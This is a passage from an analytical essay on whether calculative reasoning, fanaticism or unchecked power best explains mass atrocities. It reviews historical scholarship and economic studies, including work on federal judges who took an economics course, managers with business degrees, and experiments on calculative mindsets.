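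The definition has a second problem. A willingness to use any means is the absence of a moral constraint, which is what critics of instrumental reason object to. Everyone who organises a massacre has shown some of this willingness, so it can't distinguish fanatics from cold calculators. The distinction has to rest on certainty and hatred, and historians disagree about how much of either some of these killers had.

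The count also gives each event one main label. The Second World War appears as three entries on the list of the ten worst, and the war's victims include people who starved under the Hunger Plan, which combined calculation with Nazi doctrine. A single label can't separate the deaths caused by calculation from those caused by doctrine. Althaus and colleagues claim only that fanaticism was among the few most important causes in the eight cases, and most defenders of the enabling claim would agree.

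The sample is effectively small, even with 116 events, because the ten worst account for 68% of the deaths. The percentages therefore mostly reflect a few decisions about Hitler, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping rebels, and anyone who disagrees with those decisions will also disagree with the total.

Unchecked power explains the figures at least as well. Totalitarian governments caused 60% of the deaths and other authoritarian ones 30%, while democracies caused less than 3%. This is partly because most people lived under authoritarian rule for much of the period. Althaus and his co-authors reply that fanaticism comes first, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their views long before they had power and then built the kind of state those views required. This is plausible for those three, but many people have held similar views without ever gaining power. By their rough estimate, 500 million to a billion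 people alive today are fanatics, and very few of them will ever kill anyone.

### An exchange about the Frankfurt School

In the comments on the essay, a doctoral student in sociology defended Horkheimer and Adorno. The student wrote that their point was that societies which considered themselves enlightened had organised mass destruction, and that an ideology is most effective when its followers mistake it for reason. The student gave the example of Indonesia, where the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge in 1965–66. Western governments that claimed to stand for freedom encouraged the purge and supplied intelligence.

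One of the essay's authors answered that the Nazis rejected the Enlightenment from the start, burning books and putting the leader's intuition above evidence. They ran trains efficiently, the author said, but people had used efficient means for bad ends since antiquity, and Enlightenment thinkers meant much more by reason than efficiency. The author blamed fanatical anti-communism for the killings in Indonesia and said that liberal principles give grounds for condemning them.

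The student then narrowed the claim, saying that a society can keep its technical skill while its moral judgement weakens, and that the disagreement is about whether modern institutions make this easier. The author agreed that this can happen, but thought it happens when people abandon Enlightenment values and keep the technology. Massacres are much older than modern institutions, and most liberal democracies today are less violent than earlier societies.

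The author is right that the Nazis were not followers of the Enlightenment, but Horkheimer and Adorno never said they were. The answer about Indonesia is weaker, because if officials of a liberal democracy count as fanatics whenever they support a massacre, no massacre can count against the fanaticism explanation. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* has the opposite fault, since its preface treats antisemitism as a product of the dominant kind of reason. Another commenter pointed out that communists can also condemn Stalin in communist terms, and that officials in the British Empire had used liberal economic ideas to justify doing little about famines.

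### Killing as a policy

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino studied eight cases, including the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Cambodia and Rwanda, and concluded that mass killing is usually a deliberate policy. In *Final solutions* (2001), he argues that small groups of political or military leaders choose it to achieve their most important goals or remove their most dangerous threats. They often do so without much active help from the public, so hatred between neighbours explains less than people think. In *Final Solutions*, a review of the 2004 book that grew out of this research, Gregory Stanton describes the killing in Valentino's account as a rational choice by elites who want to gain or keep power.

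Valentino's evidence that leaders calculated contradicts the idea of massacre as an outburst of rage, but fits the view that fanatical ends drive atrocities, because a leader can choose rational means to a fanatical end. Valentino includes ideological goals, such as a communist remaking of the countryside, among the objectives that killing serves. His evidence therefore doesn't show that calculation gave leaders a reason to kill.

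Economists have asked when an entirely selfish ruler would gain from killing. Anderton and Brauer (2019), in *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, surveyed this work and traced the idea to the sociologist Helen Fein, who wrote in 1979 that genocide may "appear as a rational choice to the perpetrator". A well-known model by Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner (2015) concerns countries with oil or other natural resources.

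Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from oil and divides it equally among 10 million people, of whom 6 million belong to the ruling group and 4 million to a minority. Each person gets $1,000. If the ruling group kills the minority, it gets the minority's $4 billion a year but loses the taxes and trade the minority provided. If those were worth $300 a year per member of the minority, the loss is $1.2 billion and the ruling group gains $2.8 billion a year overall. If they were worth $1,500, the loss is $6 billion and the ruling group is $2 billion a year worse off.

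The rulers in this example fit the strong claim because they have the power to act and give the victims' lives no weight, even though they don't hate anyone. Esteban and his co-authors found that mass killings were in fact more common where natural resources were abundant and labour was less productive. This correlation may have other explanations, since oil money also helps dictators stay in power and gives rebels something to fight over. Most countries with oil have never had a mass killing.

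Atrocities are often expensive for the country that commits them. In research that Anderton and Brauer cite, genocide lowered output per worker by about 10%, and the loss was still there ten years later. Rwanda's economy shrank by 58% in 1994 and took 17 years to return to the size it would otherwise have reached. A leader who would otherwise lose office or be killed might still gain from a policy that ruined his country. So these losses are evidence against the view that killing serves a nation's economic interest, but not against the view that leaders choose it to save themselves.

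There is less research on what administration adds to a massacre once leaders have decided on it. *Appendix B to Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*, a reading list from the same survey (Anderton and Brauer 2021), has about twenty pages of studies of particular places and only about one page on the business and bureaucracy of genocide. The enabling claim depends mainly on evidence about business and bureaucracy.

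### Joining ideology to strategy

In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that scholars should stop choosing between ideology and strategy as explanations for mass killing. He agrees with Valentino that mass killing is strategic, but it seldom looks like the most efficient course to anyone who doesn't share the killers' beliefs. In 1915, Ottoman leaders feared that Armenians would side with Russia. Most Armenians did not, there were milder ways to guard against a revolt, and other European empires with similar fears about minorities did not try to annihilate them. The Ottoman leaders chose genocide because of what they already believed about Armenians.

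In his view, the beliefs that matter are mostly extreme forms of ordinary ideas about security, rather than dreams of a perfect society. Hardliners describe civilians as a threat, accuse them of serious crimes and deny that they are part of the community. They also praise violence as tough and dutiful, promise great benefits from it and insist that there is no alternative. Many of the killers believe only part of this, or go along with it because their colleagues and superiors do.

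His argument can be put in the terms of the earlier worked example. Let p be the chance that a minority will revolt, L the rulers' loss if it does, C what it costs the rulers to destroy the minority, V the minority's loss and w the weight the rulers give to it. If destroying the minority would prevent the revolt, rulers without moral constraints go ahead when

p × L > C + w × V

Suppose rulers would lose L = 100 in a revolt and C = 10 by killing a minority, which would itself lose V = 200. Rulers who see a 5% chance of revolt compare 5 with 10 and leave the minority alone, even if they give its lives no weight. Rulers who see a 50% chance but count the minority's losses at half weight compare 50 with 110 and also hold back. The rulers go ahead only if they both exaggerate the threat and give the victims no weight, because they then compare 50 with 10. The calculation is the same in each case,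 but ideology supplied the estimated chance of revolt and the weight given to the victims' losses.

This makes the conflict test harder to use. A historian who finds sober reasoning about security in the records cannot conclude that ideology was absent, because ideology may have shaped the estimate of the threat. However, Leader Maynard defines ideology very broadly, and if any political worldview counts, it is hard to imagine a mass killing without one. His theory is easier to test where rival factions faced the same crisis with different beliefs, because it predicts that the less hardline faction will almost always choose a milder response.

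He also chose the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities as one of his four main cases. It fits his account better than it fits a theory of fanaticism, because British and American leaders had no utopian programme and answered to voters. They had a doctrine about how to win and had come to regard enemy civilians as a proper target.

Mukesh Eswaran put hatred into an economic model more directly. In Eswaran (2021), *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, attackers want territory, but they also care about other people according to whether they see them as "us" or "them". The weight they give to others' welfare can be negative, which is how the earlier example represented hatred. His data for 1800 to 2020 also include wilful neglect during famines, which Althaus and colleagues mostly left out. He found that religion, ethnicity and political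 ideology were all associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. The data can't show whether these identities made people hate outsiders or only fear them.

### Judges who took an economics course

In all of these counts, the killers differed from other people in many ways besides how they reasoned. A few studies come closer to an experiment, though the harms they cover are much smaller. The largest is about American federal judges. From 1976 to 1999, the law professor Henry Manne ran a short, intensive economics course that almost half of them attended. The instructors included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson.

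Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu (2022), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of judges who had not taken it. Judges of all backgrounds applied, usually more than there were places for, and Manne admitted them in order of application. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave longer prison sentences. The difference in sentencing was clearest after 2005, when the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from official guidelines. An early draft of the paper estimated this difference at about 20%.

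The economics of crime offers a possible reason. In Gary Becker's 1968 model, if a burglar expects to gain $1,000 and has a 5% chance of being caught, only a punishment he would pay at least $20,000 to avoid will deter him. A government can double the expected punishment by catching twice as many burglars or by doubling the sentence, and doubling the sentence often looks cheaper. Becker counted the prisoner's suffering as a loss to society. A judge who remembered deterrence but forgot that loss would choose longer sentences than are optimal in the model.

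It is less clear that the judges changed because they had learned to calculate. Manne favoured free markets, and the course taught a particular set of conclusions along with the method. Later research on crime, much of it by economists, mostly found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A course based on that research might have made judges more lenient. The judges also chose to apply, and may already have been changing their minds.

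### Managers with business degrees

In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire studied what happens to workers when a company appoints a chief executive with a business degree. Within five years, wages fell by 6% in the United States and 3% in Denmark, compared with similar companies. Workers' share of company income fell by five percentage points in the United States and three in Denmark. The companies did not sell more, invest more or grow faster, and the owners kept money that workers would otherwise have received.

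The Danish records show how this happened. When foreign demand for a company's products rose for reasons unrelated to its management, managers without business degrees shared part of the extra profit with their workers, but managers with business degrees did not. The managers with business degrees were also no better at increasing sales.

A company might choose a manager with a business degree because it already plans to cut wages, so the economists looked at appointments that followed the previous manager's death or retirement. They found similar effects. They also considered whether less generous people choose to study business. Young Danes were more likely to study business if they had role models with business degrees, and the effect on wages remained when the economists used only the differences in business education that came from role models. This is good evidence that the managers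 learned something in business school that changed how they treated workers.

Calculation may not be the cause, though. Business schools have taught since the 1970s that a manager's duty is to the shareholders, a view about ends. A manager who accepted it would give workers' losses less weight even if he had never been taught to calculate. In the earlier terms, the schools may have changed w rather than the method. This distinction matters for the strong claim, which blames the reasoning itself.

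### Experiments with students and volunteers

Long Wang, Chen-Bo Zhong and Keith Murnighan (2014), in *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset*, tried to isolate the effect of calculative reasoning. They gave some volunteers a task that involved calculation and others a comparable task that did not. Everyone then played a seemingly unrelated game. In one game, a player divides money between himself and a stranger, who has to accept the split. In another, a player can earn more by lying to a stranger about which of two options is better for the stranger. Those who had calculated kept more of the money and lied more.

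This is the only one of these studies in which the experimenters decided who calculated, so selection can't explain the result. The result may not be real, though. Many experiments from that period seemed to show that a few minutes of one task changed people's moral behaviour in another, but the effects disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. Zhong had co-written one of the best known, a 2006 study which found that thinking about a bad deed made people want cleaning products. Brian Earp and colleagues (2014) repeated part of it in Britain, the United States and India and found no effect. The calculation experiments would need to be repeated on a similarly large scale before anyone could rely on them.

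Studies of economics students give mixed results. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) had students play the prisoner's dilemma for money. About 60% of economics students betrayed their partner, compared with 39% of other students. But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, so Daniele Girardi and colleagues (2021) measured students' generosity before and after a microeconomics course and compared the change with that of students on other courses. They found no clear effect on students' selfishness, whatever the content of the course. This is also some evidence against the findings of the earlier arithmetic experiments, since a semester of economics is much longer than a few minutes of arithmetic.

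### From lower wages to mass killing

Even if all of these effects are real, they are very small compared with an atrocity. In games where one player divides the money, people give away a little over a quarter of it on average. A completely selfish player keeps everything and hurts nobody. A judge who adds a year to a sentence stays within limits set by Congress, and a worker whose pay falls can look for another job.

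A small change in the weight people give to others' losses changes only decisions that were already close. In the first section's example, a plan gave group A a gain of 100 and group B a loss of 150. A planner who gives B's losses a weight of 0.7 rejects it, because 100 − 105 = −5. If a course in economics lowered the weight to 0.6, he would approve it, because 100 − 90 = +10. If B's loss were 10,000, he would reject the plan at either weight. On this reasoning, teaching people to calculate could lead to many slightly harsher decisions about wages and prison terms without leading to any massacres.

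The same planner would approve the larger plan only if he valued B's losses at less than a hundredth of A's. None of these studies found a weight nearly that low. The people in them also worked under laws, contracts and a researcher's observation, whereas the officials who planned famines and deportations had few such limits. No ethical experiment could remove those limits to test the effect of the same training without them.
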